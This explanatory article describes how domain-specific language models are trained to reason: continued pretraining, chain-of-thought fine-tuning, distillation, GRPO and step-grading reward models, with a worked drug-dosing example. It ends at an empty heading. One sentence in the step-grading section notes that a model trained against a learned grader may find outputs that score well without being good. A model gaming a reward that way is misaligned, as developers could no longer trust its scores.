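# Chain-of-thought training or more specialised text: how domain-specific language models come to reason

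## What is a domain-specific language model, and why might it reason badly?

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A domain-specific language model is one trained entirely or partly on material from a single field, such as medicine, law, finance or chess. Medicine has a great many of these models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts dozens of medical systems by how their developers built them.

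Most domain-specific models began as general ones. A developer takes a model that has already learned ordinary language, some arithmetic and a good deal about the world, and trains it further on specialised text such as case reports or contracts. A few developers train a model from scratch on only the field's own records. Either way, the model may do well on vocabulary and facts but fail on a problem that takes several steps. Ren and colleagues found that even advanced models score far better on medical exams than on decisions drawn from real hospital data.

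### A dosing problem

A man aged 70 weighs 72 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level suggests that they are working slowly. His doctor wants to prescribe a drug, invented for this example, and must halve the dose if the kidneys clear less than 60 mL of blood per minute. The Cockcroft–Gault formula for men estimates that clearance:

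(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) = (140 − 70) × 72 / (72 × 1.4) = 50 mL/min

Since 50 is below 60, the doctor halves the dose. (The 72 in the denominator is a constant of the formula. It matches this man's weight by coincidence.)

| Part of the solution | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), for men | Knowledge |
| Threshold | Halve the dose below 60 mL/min | Knowledge |
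| Substitution | Put 70, 72 and 1.4 in the right places | Procedure |
| Arithmetic | 5,040 / 100.8 = 50 | Procedure |
| Comparison | 50 is less than 60, so halve | Procedure |

A mistake in either kind of part gives the wrong dose. A model that has wrongly learned the threshold as 45 can do the arithmetic correctly and still recommend the full amount. The two kinds are also less distinct than they appear in the table. If the question is only "what dose should he get?", the model has to recognise that kidney function is relevant and choose this formula, which depends partly on knowing a fact about the drug and partly on a habitual way of approaching dosing problems.

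### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. The model processes a huge amount of unlabelled text, and at each position the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's predictions. This stage gives the model general competence in language and broad knowledge of the world, and the result is called a base model.

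Continued pretraining repeats the same exercise on an existing model, with text largely from one field. *Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce* (2025) used a trillion tokens, half of them about e-commerce. In medicine, EHR-R1 was trained on the records of 3.5 million patients. A pharmacology textbook that prints the Cockcroft–Gault formula would belong to this stage's training text.

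Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with desired responses. The training loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, measures error only on the response. For the dosing problem, the prompt would give the patient's details, and the response could be just "halve the dose" or the whole calculation.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning trace is one such series. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so once it has written 5,040 and 100.8, only a division remains.

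Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not require a worked answer. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The checker for the dosing problem needs only the number 50. But *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) points out that the model has nothing to learn from if no attempt succeeds.

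### Where the weakness comes from

A model may reason badly because it never acquired general reasoning. The chess models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) are an extreme case. Their pretraining corpus consists of human games, with each move written as four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as castling or check. The whole vocabulary has 81 tokens. Such a model may play sensible chess, but the dosing problem can't be written in its vocabulary, and no prompt will bring out an ability to handle drug doses, because its training never covered them. A model pretrained only on medical text would be a milder case, since medical text contains plenty of ordinary English and some arithmetic.

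Other models had the ability but lost it during fine-tuning. Karan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with seven billion weights, on 19,704 medical questions with expert responses. Its accuracy on new medical questions rose from 35.3% to 44.8%, but on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems, it fell from 91.8% to 36.4%. Researchers call this kind of loss forgetting. GSM8K uses much the same kind of arithmetic as the dosing problem, so a developer who looked only at the medical score would have missed a serious loss.

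A model may also have the ability to reason but not use it, because nobody trained it to write out steps. The classic example is the largest version of Google's PaLM, a general model with 540 billion weights. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) more than doubled its score on GSM8K by putting eight worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model. They then tested two variations to find out why this helped. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps; in the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than ordinary prompting, so the benefit seems to come from writing out the actual steps before the answer.

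To check for forgetting, one can compare the specialised model with its parent. To check for an unused ability, one can show the model a few worked examples and see whether it improves. The second test can mislead with weak models. Wei and colleagues found that models well below about 100 billion weights wrote fluent but nonsensical chains of thought, which lowered their scores. That size limit is long out of date, as the seven-billion-weight Qwen model's score of 91.8% shows, but a model still needs some competence for a prompt to draw out.

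### Early evidence that fine-tuning damages reasoning

The early evidence for the forgetting explanation comes from Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju's *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). They took GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a compressed version of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of three datasets: MedQA (questions from the US medical licensing exam), CosmosQA (common-sense reading comprehension) and GSM8K. They then tested every copy on all three datasets and on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. The models answered directly in one condition and wrote numbered steps first in the other.

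For Llama 3, the accuracy with written steps came out as follows, in per cent:

| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | CosmosQA | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.2 | 77.8 | 64.2 | 85.2 |
| Tuned on MedQA | 69.8 | 62.2 | 57.4 | 80.6 |
| Tuned on CosmosQA | 50.8 | 61.8 | 16.0 | 62.2 |
| Tuned on GSM8K | 67.8 | 74.8 | 51.8 | 80.8 |

Every figure fell, including those on the dataset that the copy was trained on. The MedQA results are the most relevant to a domain-specific model. Fine-tuning on MedQA raised the copy's score on that exam from 53.0% to 58.4% when it answered directly, but lowered it from 64.2% to 57.4% when it wrote out steps. Writing out steps had therefore added about eleven points before fine-tuning, but took away one point afterwards.

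The larger models lost less accuracy. After tuning on MedQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K with written steps fell from 74.8% to 60.4%, while GPT-4's fell from 94.6% to 93.4%. Lobo and colleagues conjecture that larger models need smaller weight changes to learn a new task.

The researchers also read some of the chains. When asked about a man with a painful red eye, the Llama copy fine-tuned on CosmosQA spent ten steps repeating, in nearly identical words, that blurry vision and pain are serious and need attention before it named a diagnosis. On a problem about a wheat trader, a fine-tuned copy left the transport cost out of the profit per bag, reached 40 bags, changed its answer to 29, and then repeated that number until the output ended. The untuned model had set up the right equation and found the correct answer, 50.

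How much weight can the study bear? Most of the effect sits in one small, compressed model, though it persisted when the team varied the number of weights that fine-tuning could change. The learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights, was twenty times higher for the MedQA copy of Llama than for the GSM8K copy, so the table cannot rank the datasets by how much harm they do. And there is an awkward detail about the cause. The team trained on bare answers for MedQA and CosmosQA, which suggests an obvious story: train a model to skip the steps and its steps get worse. But for GSM8K they used the worked solutions that come with the dataset, because bare answers had produced no improvement, and that copy also lost twelve points on GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning. Missing steps in the training data cannot be the whole explanation. (The study also asked whether the written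 steps really determine the answers, which is a separate matter from accuracy.)

### What later studies found

Later work confirms the damage and shows that its size varies widely. When Karan and colleagues tuned the same Qwen model on chemistry instead of medicine, GSM8K accuracy fell only to 87.1%. They attribute forgetting largely to the style of the training text, arguing that expert responses the model would have been unlikely to write itself force large changes in its weights. One of their comparisons, in which they had the model rewrite the medical responses in its own words and then trained it on the rewritten versions, supports this rather well. Medical accuracy was about the same, at 45.7%, but GSM8K accuracy was 82.1% instead of 36.4%. However, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model trained on rewritten responses scored 57.1%, below both the 61.4% of the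 model trained on the originals and the 68.7% it had started with.

Continued pretraining carries the same risk. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), which describes a Chinese medical model, reports that when a well-trained base model was trained further, it had difficulty gaining medical ability without losing general ability, particularly if it had already been through the final phase of pretraining. In the e-commerce work, higher learning rates lowered scores on general tests more, and the team settled on a tenth of the peak rate used in the original pretraining.

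Many current models reason in a marked-off block before they answer, and a model can stop doing this without losing the ability to reason. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose responses held an explanation and an answer but no reasoning block. They then counted how often each model still produced a complete, non-empty reasoning trace. For two of the four, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the rate on chemistry questions fell to zero while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B still produced a proper trace 60% of the time. Its accuracy was 80% overall and 98% on the problems where it produced one. Those may have been the easier problems, so the 98% probably overstates the model's ability, but it is still hard to reconcile with the ability having been lost.

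*Preserving the trace* (Li and Debnath, 2026), an engineering article from the cloud company Crusoe, gives a simple mechanism for one such collapse. Li and Debnath trained a small Qwen reasoning model to sort customer messages into categories. The software that formats Qwen's training examples inserts an empty reasoning block wherever the data contains no reasoning, so every example trained the model to open the block and immediately close it. The share of responses with any reasoning fell from 100% to zero. This mechanism cannot explain every case, because a Llama model in Twist and colleagues' experiments kept its traces on 71% of chemistry questions when the examples included an empty block, and on none when the block was left out.

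*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compared three medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. The medical models had very similar weights to the general ones and activated largely the same internal units on medical articles. Yet when the researchers subtracted the weight changes made by fine-tuning from one of the medical models, its average accuracy on medical tests fell from 72.4% to 25.3%. Small changes in weights can evidently greatly alter a model's behaviour, so similar weights do not guarantee that a medical model can still use the general model's reasoning abilities.

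### The two remedies

A developer whose medical model gets the dosing problem wrong has two broad options.

One option is continued pretraining on more text from the field, which would supply the knowledge rows of the table. Pharmacology texts contain the formula, its constant and the thresholds for real drugs, but somebody would have to write the label for the invented drug and add it to the corpus. Such text would probably supply less of the procedure. A case report is likely to mention that clearance was 50 mL/min and that the doctor halved the dose, but leave out the multiplication. Li and Debnath observe the same about business data, which records what people decided but seldom how they reached the decision.

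The other is training on written reasoning. The developer collects or generates solutions that put the patient's numbers into the formula, work out 5,040 and 100.8, divide, compare the result with 60 and only then state the dose. From many examples with different patients' numbers, the model should learn which value goes where, what to calculate next and when to compare. It can't learn from them the threshold for a drug they don't mention.

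Chain-of-thought training and more specialised text may have different effects depending on why a model reasons badly. More chess games will not teach a chess model to calculate a dose. More medical text could further weaken the arithmetic of a model that is already forgetting it. A model that only lacks the habit of writing out steps might need very few traces. But the remedies overlap, which makes them hard to compare fairly. A trace that begins by stating the Cockcroft–Gault formula teaches the formula as well as the procedure, and a textbook with worked examples teaches some of the procedure along with the facts. If a model improves after training on such traces, it may have benefited from the facts or from the procedure.

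## How does chain-of-thought supervision train a model?

Chain-of-thought supervision is training in which the model learns to produce the reasoning trace as well as the final answer, or a grader scores both. To use it on dosing problems, a developer collects questions with known answers, obtains a written solution to each, discards the bad solutions and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Many developers then add reinforcement learning.

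### Collecting questions and traces

Exam questions are a convenient starting point because they come with an answer key. In *DianJin-R1*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a financial reasoning model at Alibaba Cloud largely from CFLUE, a set of 38,638 multiple-choice questions from mock exams for Chinese financial qualifications. They dropped questions that were shorter than 15 tokens, that several small general models all answered correctly, or that GPT-4o flagged as ambiguous.

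Each question then needs a written solution. Experts can write these, and most CFLUE questions already come with an expert's explanation. But experts are expensive, and *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) notes that human solutions may be terse or unlike anything the model would write. A more common method is distillation, in which a stronger model (the teacher) writes the traces for a weaker one (the student). Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. A developer can also show a model the known answer and ask for the steps that lead to it. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes methods in which the student rewrites solutions this way, which keeps the wording close to its own. However, a model told to reach 50 can write steps that arrive at 50 but don't follow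 from one another.

Sometimes no single model can write the whole trace reliably. Zhu and colleagues built traces for checking whether customer-service agents had followed financial regulations. They turned the guidelines into a flowchart, assigned a general model to each condition, and had GPT-4o merge the partial answers into one trace.

The usual filter keeps a trace only if its final answer matches the known one. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, write the resulting training set as

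D = {(question, trace, answer) : answer = known answer}

This filter misses some errors. Suppose a trace for the dosing problem swaps the patient's age and weight. The clearance comes out as (140 − 72) × 70 / (72 × 1.4) = 47.2, which is still below 60, so the trace reaches the correct decision to halve the dose. The filter keeps this trace if the answer key contains only the dose decision, but drops it if the key contains the correct clearance of 50. Zhu and colleagues added a second check, in which GPT-4o compared each trace with the expert explanation. DeepSeek-R1 had three tries at each question, and if it failed, the team set the question aside for reinforcement learning.

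Every step in a training trace may not have to be right. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Chandra and colleagues in which traces that a language model had paraphrased could make better training data than manually constructed ones, even when the paraphrases contained errors.

### The loss, with and without the trace

Supervised fine-tuning lowers this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

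The sum is over the tokens of the desired response. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.02 if the probability is 0.98.

For the dosing problem, a bare answer and a full trace might look like this as training targets, if each word, number, symbol and full stop counts as one token:

| Target | Text | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Halve the dose. | 4 |
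| Trace plus answer | 140 − 70 = 70. 70 × 72 = 5040. 72 × 1.4 = 100.8. 5040 / 100.8 = 50. 50 < 60. Halve the dose. | 32 |

Real tokenizers split numbers such as 100.8 into pieces, so the true counts would be somewhat higher. The imbalance between reasoning and answer tokens is larger in practice. The multiple-choice examples in DianJin-R1's training data average 807 tokens of reasoning and 96 of answer, so nearly nine-tenths of the terms in the loss come from the reasoning. The answer tokens also include a short summary of the reasoning.

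What each prediction requires matters more than the number of tokens. With the bare answer, the model has to recall the formula, put in the numbers, multiply, divide and compare, all in computing the single token "Halve" straight after the prompt. Training can also lower the loss by teaching the model a shortcut, such as the fact that old patients with high creatinine usually need less of the drug. A model that learns only this association will get most patients right but fail on those near the threshold.

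With the trace, each prediction is a small step, such as "5040" right after "70 × 72 =" or "Halve" right after "50 < 60." These steps recur from one patient to the next, which gives the model far more practice at them than one decision per patient would.

Yu and colleagues describe an intermediate method, SFTKey, which keeps the trace in the text but counts only the answer tokens in the loss, so that long reasoning does not outweigh the conclusion. In the example, the loss again counts only four tokens, though they are now easy to predict. On its own, such a loss would train a model to derive a conclusion from a trace but not to write the trace.

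### What imitation can miss

During fine-tuning, the model makes every prediction from correct text that it didn't write, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it writes "140 − 72 = 68" in the first line, each later step builds on the mistake, and the short target above has no example of noticing an error and going back. Traces from strong reasoning models often contain such corrections, which is one reason to use them.

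The loss also gives every token the same weight. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, argue that this is why student models fail to learn when to think hard, because filler words count as much as the steps that the solution depends on. Tokens that the model already predicts well do, however, change its parameters very little. In the dosing trace, the hard part is to recognise that kidney function matters and to choose the formula. The model has done both by the time it has written "140 − 70", which takes up three of the 32 tokens, and only arithmetic remains.

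Suppose every dosing question in the training data calls for Cockcroft–Gault. A student model could achieve a low training loss while learning to begin every dosing answer with 140 minus the patient's age, even when the liver clears the drug. Phan and colleagues warn more generally that fitting a model to solutions far from what it would write itself can produce superficial imitation or memorisation.

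Imitation sometimes works. Hu and colleagues compared six students of DeepSeek-R1 with general models of the same sizes and families on arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems. The students averaged 90.0% accuracy, and the general models averaged 85.7%.

### Reasoning before the answer or explanation after it

The trace can also come after the answer. In their survey of chain-of-thought fine-tuning, *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call the usual order pre-thinking and the reverse post-thinking. A post-thinking target for the dosing problem would be "Halve the dose." followed by the calculation. It has the same 32 tokens, but the model now predicts the four answer tokens from the prompt alone, as in answer-only training. The explanation may still help indirectly, because learning to write it changes the same weights that produce the answer, but it can't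 help the model work out this patient's clearance before answering. This fits the prompting experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which steps written after the answer brought no noticeable gain.

With post-thinking, the user gets the answer at once and can cut off the explanation, and an arithmetic mistake in the explanation can't change the answer already given. Chen and colleagues recommend it for small models, which usually handle simple tasks and make more mistakes in their chains. This advice seems doubtful for a problem like the dosing one, since a model that can't multiply reliably when it writes out the steps is unlikely to do better without them.

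Another option is to train one model to give the reasoning and the answer as two separate tasks, each with its own instruction. Chen and colleagues report that training is often more stable this way than with post-thinking, but that the reasoning and the answer disagree more often than with pre-thinking.

### Small students and strong teachers

Distilling from the strongest available teacher went wrong for the smallest of the Ministral 3 models, built by the French company Mistral. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Ministral 3* that plain supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces left the three-billion-weight model brittle and far too wordy, with much repetition and some outputs that never ended.

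A strong teacher's traces are full of phrases such as "Wait, let me check that." These phrases depend little on the problem, so a small student model can learn them easily. The check itself requires redoing a calculation, which the student may not be able to do. Copying the phrase lowers the loss whether or not a real check follows. A student that writes "wait" but cannot complete the check may well write it again.

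Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested the effect of size directly. They took 7,500 competition-style math problems and had one teacher write long, reflective solutions and another write short ones. They then trained students of different sizes on each set. These are the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five math benchmarks:

| Student's weights | Long traces | Short traces |
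|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The small students did better with short traces and the large ones with long traces. Llama students showed the same pattern. The tokens that shifted most in the students' predictions were mainly stylistic words, such as "wait", "but" and "let". The three-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on a mixture of one part long traces to four parts short ones, better than with either kind alone.

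However, the study did not compare the trained students with the same models before distillation. When Kajitsuka and colleagues reran it with that comparison, most of the students were worse after training. The table therefore mostly shows which traces do less harm. They then tested 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and distillation usually helped. In the comparison of long and short traces, the smallest students learned better from the weaker teacher on only two of the ten tasks analysed. The test sets were small and most results come from single runs, but the size rule clearly does not hold for every task.

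It is easier to show that students copy their teachers' style than that copying it harms them. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) blended a reasoning model and a short-answer model in varying proportions to make teachers, then trained students of 0.5 to 1 billion weights on the teachers' solutions. The students' use of hesitation words closely followed their teachers'. The researchers then took the students of the pure reasoning models and removed the part of their weight changes that recurred across students whose teachers still reasoned before answering. This part made up 47% to 72% of the changes by squared size. Removing it made hesitation words at least 90% less frequent and mostly left short, complete solutions, so the style was at least partly separable from the ability to produce an answer. But the students scored below their untrained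 versions in 41 of 54 combinations, including most of those with the pure short-answer teacher. Removing the style did not, on average, bring them back above that level, so long-windedness can't have been the only problem.

Hu and colleagues examined whether students use their extra tokens on the problems that need them. DeepSeek-R1 tends to write more on problems that take people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64 between its token counts and human response times. The correlation was 0.34 for its students, lower than the 0.53 for the comparison models. Hu and colleagues conclude that students multiply their length by about 2.44 whatever the difficulty. They got that number by fitting a line to average tokens per correct answer, so it is weak evidence about individual problems, but the lower correlation does suggest that the students learned the teacher's length better than they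 learned when length is useful.

Mistral's remedy was logit distillation. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. Plain fine-tuning gives the student only the token that the teacher happened to write, while logit distillation gives it the teacher's probabilities for every possible token:

loss = −Σ over positions Σ over tokens q(token) × log p(token)

Here q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. Suppose that after "50 < 60." the teacher gives "Halve" a probability of 0.9 and "Wait" 0.05, but by chance writes "Wait". Plain fine-tuning treats "Wait" as the one right continuation, whereas logit distillation still trains the student mostly towards "Halve". This may be why the method made Mistral's small model less wordy and its later reinforcement learning more stable. Liu and colleagues give no scores for the comparison, and mention that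 their smallest model was also unusually sensitive to training settings. Kajitsuka and colleagues note that the method can be hard to use, because the logits of proprietary teachers are often unavailable and models from different families divide text into different tokens.

A developer can also test whether a trace suits a particular student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a procedure that reveals part of a correct trace, lets the student continue from there, and records how often it reaches the right answer. A student that is shown "5040 / 100.8 =" and still can't finish will probably gain little from copying the whole solution.

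### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

Reinforcement learning replaces the teacher's traces with the model's own. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with one another. Phan and colleagues give the central formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model attempts the dosing problem four times, and the checker gives a reward of 1 for a clearance of 50 and 0 for any other answer.

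| Attempt | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 50 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Creatinine left out | 70 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Age and weight swapped | 47.2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Stopped before dividing | none | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) = 0.433. The successful attempt therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

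Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. For each token, the algorithm multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and it limits the gain from changing that ratio. If the limit is 20%, raising the probability of a token in the successful attempt by more than 20% brings no further gain from that batch. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Phan and colleagues leave this penalty out, partly to encourage exploration.

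If two of the four attempts had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. If all four had failed, or all four had succeeded, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. The standard deviation measures how much the attempts' rewards differ, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains. Dr. GRPO, a variant, does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages would be 0.75 and −0.25 when one attempt in four succeeds. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which all the attempts succeed or all fail.

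Failing every attempt at a problem is a serious obstacle for weak models, and a good reason to fine-tune them on traces first. In a simulation by Phan and colleagues, ordinary GRPO improved performance on the easy problems but not on the hard ones. Their method reveals the beginning of a reference solution after a failure and a little more after each further failure. If the model then writes a better solution than its unaided attempts, they fine-tune it on its own solution, with the hint removed from the prompt.

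Multiple-choice questions also make it less likely that every attempt fails, but this is less useful because a model can succeed by guessing. Zhu and colleagues ran GRPO on 4,096 of the questions for which DeepSeek-R1 had not produced an acceptable trace. The model made eight attempts at each question, with separate rewards for a correct answer and the right format. Eight random guesses at a four-option question include at least one correct answer 90% of the time, so training may have reinforced some attempts that were correct only by luck.

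GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a useless digression in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the steps that mattered. Hu and colleagues are therefore too generous to GRPO when they argue that reinforcement learning avoids the weakness of imitation because long reasoning survives only if it helps to reach the right answer. If the checker tests only the dose decision, the attempt that swapped age and weight also counts as a success. The rewards become 1, 0, 1 and 0, and training reinforces the swap as strongly as the correct calculation.

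### Grading the steps

Process supervision grades each step of a trace, usually with a process reward model, which is trained to score steps. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole trace.

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, built such a grader for medicine from an eight-billion-weight Llama model. After each step the grader predicts a plus or a minus, and the probability of a plus is the step's score, r. With a label y of 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

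loss = −Σ over steps [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

The whole trace then gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the grader gave 0.1 to "140 − 72 = 68" and 0.9 to each later line, the trace with the swapped numbers would score 0.1 despite its correct conclusion.

Labels are hard to get because human experts are slow and expensive, so many developers estimate them by sampling. A model continues from the step several times, and the label depends on how many of the continuations reach the right answer. Yun and colleagues object that this penalises sound early steps. If the model that writes the continuations uses 45 as the threshold by mistake, every continuation from "140 − 70 = 70" will end with the full dose, and a correct step will get a minus. A wrong step can also be labelled correct, because the line with the swapped numbers can lead to the right answer, "halve the dose", every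 time. Yun and colleagues instead gave a large language model the known answer and relevant passages from guidelines and the medical literature, and had it judge each step. Its labels agreed with physicians' judgments more closely than the sampled ones did.

In *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) labelled each step of financial reasoning using the share of eight continuations that succeed, a language model's judgement of the step's quality, and a check of the step's facts against definitions taken from expert explanations. They also labelled whole traces, giving credit for a correct answer and for mentioning the relevant financial concepts. Under their formula, a trace with a wrong answer still passes if it mentions more than five-sixths of those concepts.

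The grader was nevertheless useful for choosing training data. A seven-billion-weight Qwen model scored 45.3% on CFLUE before fine-tuning and 43.8% after fine-tuning on randomly selected traces. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 traces that Fin-PRM ranked highest raised its score to 58.2%. Traces selected by two graders built for mathematics raised it to 56.5% and 57.1%, so most of the gain came from using a competent grader, and specialising it in finance added only a point or two. In reinforcement learning, adding Fin-PRM's scores to the reward for correct answers raised accuracy by 3.3 points over that reward alone.

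A learned grader can be wrong, and a model trained against it may find outputs that score well without being good. Where a field has explicit rules, a program can check the steps instead. *Beyond Outcome Verification* applies this to judging the risk of bias in medical studies, a task with published criteria and fixed decision paths, and reports results 6.5% better than rewarding only the final label. A program could also check much of the dosing problem. A calculator can verify each line of arithmetic, and a short script can confirm that 70 is the patient's age and 72 his weight. Only the choice of formula and the threshold would still need checking against a medical source.

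## How much does a larger specialised corpus help?

Continued pretraining uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, except that it counts every token of a document, because there is no prompt to leave out. As in fine-tuning, tokens that the model already predicts well change it very little, because training pushes up the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose that a developer's corpus contains a pharmacology textbook and the label of the invented drug from the dosing problem. A general model's training data probably included the Cockcroft–Gault formula many times, so the model might give the opening "140" a probability of 0.98, and the push is then 0.02. The label was not in that data. If the model gives the "60" in "halve the dose below 60 mL/min" a probability of 0.2, the push is 0.8, or 40 times as strong.

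The value of a specialised corpus depends on how much of it is new to the model, as well as on its size. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining small translation models, with 160 million weights, on English and Japanese text. Some models also saw English–Japanese sentence pairs during pretraining, and all were then fine-tuned on those pairs. Including the pairs during pretraining lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary text, and by about 5% when it made up only 0.1%.

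A developer who adapts someone else's model usually can't work out this overlap, because few companies disclose their pretraining data. The problem is acute in medicine, where much of the literature is public and a "medical" corpus may consist largely of text that the general model has already seen. A general model is unlikely to have seen private material. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes the software company C3 AI, whose in-house type system does not appear in public training data. When models could only look up the documentation, they passed 11% of the company's coding tests.

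### Medical models and their parents

By 2024, developers typically adapted each strong new general model to medicine and reported better exam scores. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven of these medical language models with the exact general models they came from. An extended version by Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, raised the number to ten and added questions about clinical notes. The developers of three of the seven model families in the extended version had not themselves compared their models with the general models they came from, and none of the seven families' developers had tested whether the gains could be due to chance.

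A prompt whose wording and layout suit one language model may not suit another, so the researchers tuned the prompt for each model separately. They combined each of 11 layouts (ten random and one default) with each of ten sets of example questions and answers, and chose whichever of the 110 combinations scored best on validation questions.

They then estimated how much of each difference could be luck. From a test of, say, 500 questions, a program draws 500 at random, allowing repeats, and records the difference in accuracy between the two models. It does this 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of those differences lies entirely above zero, the medical model wins; if it lies entirely below, the medical model loses; otherwise the two tie. With three examples in the prompt, the results were as follows, in per cent of comparisons:

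| Models and questions | Medical model better | Tied | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, medical knowledge | 12.1 | 49.8 | 38.2 |
| Ten models, clinical notes | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |

The clinical-note questions covered, for instance, whether a patient had diabetes, what an abbreviation stood for, or whether a statement followed from the record. Most of the published adaptation corpora drew on journal articles, which are very different from hurried hospital notes, and this may explain why the extra training helped so little on these questions. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on the task itself, the medical models gained an average of 1.6% on knowledge questions and showed no significant improvement on notes.

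Only four of the ten models were adapted using articles and guidelines alone. The corpora of the three Med42 models included exam questions and flashcards, Clinical-Camel's included chat conversations, and the makers of the two OpenBioLLM models did not disclose theirs. The results therefore apply to medical adaptation as developers practised it up to 2024, which involved more than continued pretraining. The scoring also required an exact match with the answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning. The finding is solid within those limits, and the team showed that using a single fixed prompt without significance tests would have made the medical models look better than they were.

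### Unseen clinical cases

Exam questions circulate online, so a model may have met them in training. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, looked for material that the medical models were unlikely to have seen. They used 347 multiple-choice case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 140 from *JAMA*. These are some of the scores on the first set, in per cent:

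| Medical model | Score | General model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 30.0 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 64.3 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 74.1 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 74.6 |
| BioMistral-7B | 37.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 46.4 |
| Med42-70B | 56.5 | Llama-2-70B-chat | 43.5 |

Dorfner and colleagues offer forgetting as one explanation for the poor results. But in several of these pairs, the medical model was not trained from the general model it is compared with. According to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B comes from the plain Llama-3-8B base model, whereas the general model in the table had also received Meta's instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. OpenBioLLM-70B does come from the instruction-tuned version, and it scored about as well as the general model. BioMistral comes from an earlier release of Mistral than the one in the table. Some of the 34-point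 gap in the first row may therefore reflect instruction tuning that the medical model never had, rather than forgetting.

Three of the older medical models at first gave incomprehensible answers, and the team had to rearrange the prompt for them. Even then, Meditron-7B scored 4.9%, far below chance on questions with four or five options. Such a low score is weak evidence about medical knowledge. The larger OpenBioLLM provides better evidence that specialised training can harm performance, because it started from the same model as its rival. It did worse than that rival on questions about long patient records, particularly when the correct answer was that the record did not contain the information.

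### German medical text

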